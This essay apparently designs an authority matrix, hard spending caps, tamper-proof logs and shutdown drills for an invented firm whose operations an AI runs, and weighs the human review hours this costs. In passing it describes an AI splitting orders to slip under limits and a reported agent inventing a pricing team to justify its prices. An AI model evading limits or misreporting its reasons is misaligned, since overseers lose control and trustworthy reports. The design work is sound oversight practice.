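Suppose a company with 200 employees sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and has revenue of $40 million a year. It puts an AI in charge of daily operations under a human chief executive. The AI holds no legal office. A rules program, which is ordinary software without a language model, checks each of the AI's requests against the limits on its authority before the request is carried out.

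| Decision | Initiates | Approves | Carries out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | AI | Rules program within the limits, purchasing manager above them | Payment system | Finance assistant, on a random one in 20 small orders |
| Prices | AI | Rules program within the limits, sales director beyond them | Online shop's software | Finance assistant, on weekly margins and giveaways |
| Contracts | AI, with a draft | Finance director, or the board above the limit | Chief executive signs | Company lawyer, before the signature |
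| Hiring | AI, with a shortlist for an approved vacancy | Manager with the vacancy, after an interview | Head of people makes the offer | Personnel assistant, on references before the offer |
| Dismissal | Worker's manager or the attendance software | Head of people, after hearing the worker | Worker's manager | Another director, on appeal |
| Borrowing | Finance director, using the AI's cash forecast | Board | Chief executive signs | Outside auditor, against the bank's records |
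| Strategy | AI or any executive | Chief executive for small trials, board for the rest | Chief executive, with the AI's help | Board, against dated predictions |
| The AI's own permissions | Person who answers for that kind of decision | Board | IT manager | Outside auditor |

The limits are just as important as the roles.

| Decision | Single limit | Cumulative limit | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
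| Purchases by the AI alone | $2,000 per order | $5,000 per supplier and $25,000 in total per week | Purchasing manager |
| Prices set by the AI alone | 5 percent per change, never below cost | 10 percent a month, and $3,000 a week in discounts, refunds, credits and free goods | Sales director |
| Contracts | $100,000 without the board, none signed by the AI | $250,000 per supplier per year without the board | Finance director |
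| Hiring | One approved vacancy per offer, none made by the AI | Annual payroll budget | Head of people |
| Dismissal | None by the AI, including suspensions | More than two in a month go to the chief executive | Head of people |
| Borrowing | Every loan goes to the board | $2 million of debt, above which shareholders decide | Finance director |
| Strategy | $5,000 per trial without the board | $20,000 in trials per quarter | Chief executive |
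| The AI's own permissions | No increase without the board | No limit more than doubles in a year | Chief executive |

The $2,000 comes from the break-even rule and assumes that a bad order loses the whole amount. An AI with no track record would start much lower, so people would review nearly everything at first. The weekly total limits what the AI can spend by itself to $1.3 million a year, or about 3 percent of revenue, however many orders it places.

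### How the matrix differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary authority matrix is a document that people read and remember. Luna lost track of its own handbook, and Seymour Cash gave up its powers because of forged board papers. In this company, the rules program therefore holds the limits, the staff handbook and the list of directors. The AI can read them but not change them, and chat messages have no effect on them. The attendance software opens a case at the third late arrival, whether or not the AI remembers the rule.

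The cumulative limits cover every agent that the AI directs. Otherwise, the operations chief could get around the limit per supplier by giving four laptop orders to four purchasing agents with separate budgets. Trumpler and colleagues count coordination, which includes assigning work to other agents, as the kind of delegated authority with the most influence over a system.

They also count interpreting and prioritising information as delegated authority. This affects the strategy row, because an AI that chooses which supplier problems to mention has already made part of the board's decision. The finance director therefore sends the board its figures directly from the accounts, and the AI has to list the options it rejected.

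People do most of the checking, because an AI checker can share the blind spots of the AI it checks, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's. Using different models, as Nadella suggests, would help with some errors, but not with those that all the models make, as with Luna's doubtful applicant. The company can use a second model to flag suspicious orders for the finance assistant, but it shouldn't count that model's approval as a check, and the random sample should include orders the model didn't flag.

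The AI drafts contracts but never signs them. The company loses little by having a person sign six contracts a month. Trumpler and colleagues note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate with many of its suppliers, but the right to negotiate is separate from the right to sign. The company also tells its regular suppliers that the AI can only place orders on standard terms.

Each kind of decision has one named person who answers for it, which rules out Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. The purchasing manager can't fairly be blamed for each of 400 orders a month that she never saw. She answers instead for whether the limits are sensible, whether the sampling takes place and what she does when it turns up an error. She can lower the AI's limits immediately without asking anyone, but needs the board's approval to raise them.

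Anyone on that list can also stop the AI. As a drill, once a quarter the IT manager switches it off without warning, in the middle of an order, and leaves it off for a working day. The company records how long the shutdown takes, whether any orders go through afterwards and how soon a person can serve a customer. Luna's shop would have failed this drill in June, when nobody could take payment. The drill should also include blocking payments at the bank, since signed mandates are hard to withdraw.

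Ordinary software keeps the log, and the AI has no permission to edit it. The log records each request, including those the rules program rejected, along with the rule that applied and the result. If the AI's order for 16 laptops were rejected and it then placed four orders for four laptops each, someone reading the log could see that it had split the order, which might not be clear from the completed orders alone. The AI may add its reasons, but the company treats them as the AI's own account because they can be false. For example, one of Andon Labs' agents invented a pricing team to explain its prices.

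The matrix halves the AI's limits whenever the supplier changes the model or the company makes a major change to the AI's instructions or tools. To restore the limits, staff replay past purchasing and pricing decisions through the new version. They also replay past disciplinary cases, because the AI still prepares those files. When Andon Labs replayed its one dismissal with different models, the results varied widely, so the supplier's contract should require notice before any change of model.

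The AI can report that a limit is blocking its work, but it can't request a higher one. Someone accountable for that kind of decision has to make the request. Moonpig's chief executive is already under the same restriction.

### When practice departs from the matrix

Companies don't always follow their own matrices, and Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents make this more dangerous. In Shariff's account, authority exists in five places at once: people's roles and influence, the company's business terms, its written procedures, its software permissions, and the outside world that its decisions affect. Different teams maintain the company's versions on different schedules, so the versions stop matching. People have used their judgement to make up for the differences, and an AI agent removes that judgement.

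Shariff discusses a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. Suppose the head has told her not to bother asking below $2,000, and the accounting software accepts any payment up to $10,000. The treasurer knows which invoices the head would want to see. An AI agent with her login might pay $9,900 without asking anyone, because the software's limit is the only one it has been given.

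Shariff proposes describing each right to decide with six items: the actor, the action, its object, the context, the chain of justification, and a score for the gap between documented and practised authority. To estimate the score, a company would compare its decision logs with its rules, map who influences whom, and ask its staff structured questions. People from the business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm the result. Nobody has validated the method, and Shariff describes it as a research agenda.

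This idea is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A company can make a rough start without the full method. Suppose the purchasing manager approved all 30 of last month's orders above $2,000 but, according to the log, opened the supplier's quote for only 12 of them. The AI in effect decided the other 18, or 60 percent, although the matrix assigns all 30 decisions to her. She may not have read every quote she opened, so the true figure could be higher. To check, the company could mix a few obviously bad orders in with the real ones and see whether she approves them.

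Shariff also expects power to move to whoever controls an agent's goals and permissions. In this company, that could easily be the IT manager, who has no authority to buy ovens but could change the instructions of the AI that has it. Under the matrix, changes to the AI's goals therefore need the board's approval and the auditor's check, just as changes to its permissions do.

### The hours it takes

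The main objection to such a structure is that reviewing an AI's work enough to make it safe removes the reason for using one. Whether that is true depends on how many hours the reviews take. The estimates below are guesses for the invented company.

| Work | Basis | Human hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 20 of 400 small orders, and 30 larger ones, at half an hour each | 25 |
| Prices | An hour a week, and eight exceptions at half an hour each | 8 |
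| Contracts | Six, at three hours each | 18 |
| Hiring | 30 a year, at eight hours each | 20 |
| Dismissal | Six a year, at four hours each | 2 |
| Borrowing | Forecasts and bank records | 2 |
| Strategy | Trials and board papers | 10 |
| Permissions | Log reviews, shutdown drills and model updates | 15 |
| Total | | 100 |

That is a little over half of one full-time job. People would have to do most of this work even without an AI, including interviewing applicants, reading contracts and discussing strategy. The extra work is the random sample of purchases (10 hours), the weekly price check (4 hours) and the work on permissions (15 hours), which total 29 hours a month. At $60 an hour, the extra work costs about $21,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of revenue.

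Suppose employees used to spend an hour preparing each of the 430 monthly orders. The AI then saves 430 hours on purchasing alone, or about 400 after the extra checks. If a person reviewed all 400 small orders instead of 20, the checks would take another 190 hours and reduce the saving to 211. The objection is therefore partly right about complete review, which would use up half the gain, but much weaker against limits and sampling.

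How much work delegation saves depends on how long a decision takes to check compared with making it. Checking an order against a price list is quick, but a director who wants to know whether the AI overlooked a better acquisition may have to redo most of the research, so delegation saves her very little. The objection is strongest for strategy, where the company also has the least evidence that the AI is competent.

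Sampling lets some errors through. If the AI's error rate rose to 10 percent, it would on average place about 20 bad orders over two weeks before the finance assistant found one. At an average of $250 each, the company would lose at most about $5,000, which is less than the cost of three months of the extra checks.

More orders don't necessarily require more reviewers. If the AI placed 4,000 orders a month under the same weekly cap, the average order could be only about $25. An assistant who still checked 20 a month would again find the first error after about two weeks. By then the AI would have placed about 200 bad orders, but they would still cost about $5,000. The company needs more review when it raises the cap, because more money is at risk.

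The hours also don't include delays. If a supplier fails at three in the morning, the AI can't place a $30,000 replacement order until the purchasing manager wakes up. She could approve a few emergency suppliers and amounts in advance, but only for emergencies she has thought of. A company that loses a lot of money to such delays may reasonably choose a higher limit and accept more risk.

### Can people stay in the loop?

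Andon Labs doubts that arrangements like this can last. When it opened Luna's shop, it gave its guarantee about the employees' livelihoods but also predicted that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" and that such guarantees would become "intractable", according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. The company says it runs the shop because this future is coming regardless, and that it wants to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold.

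The forecast is plausible if being in the loop means approving every action, since nobody can follow an agent that works a thousand times faster than a person. But people can still set a weekly cap for such an agent, and software can enforce it however fast the agent works.

The forecast is least convincing about people's livelihoods, which were its subject. A company of 200 people doesn't have more employees to dismiss because its AI is faster. Six hearings a year would still take 24 hours if the AI were a thousand times faster, and Andon Labs itself found the time to review its one dismissal. A much larger company would have more hearings, but also more managers to hold them.

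Competition is a better argument for the forecast. A rival that lets its AI sign contracts within minutes might win customers who would otherwise wait days for a signature. The company could respond by letting its own AI sign small standard contracts, with a cap on their total value. The pressure would be harder to resist if skipping reviews also saved the rival a lot of money, but here the extra checks cost only 0.05 percent of revenue.

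People may also stop checking the AI's work without anyone deciding that they should. In a busy month, the finance assistant might check five orders instead of 20, and if nothing went wrong, she might check five the next month as well. The rules program can guard against this by tying the AI's weekly limit to the share of checks she completes. If she completes only a quarter, the limit falls from $25,000 to $6,250 until she catches up.
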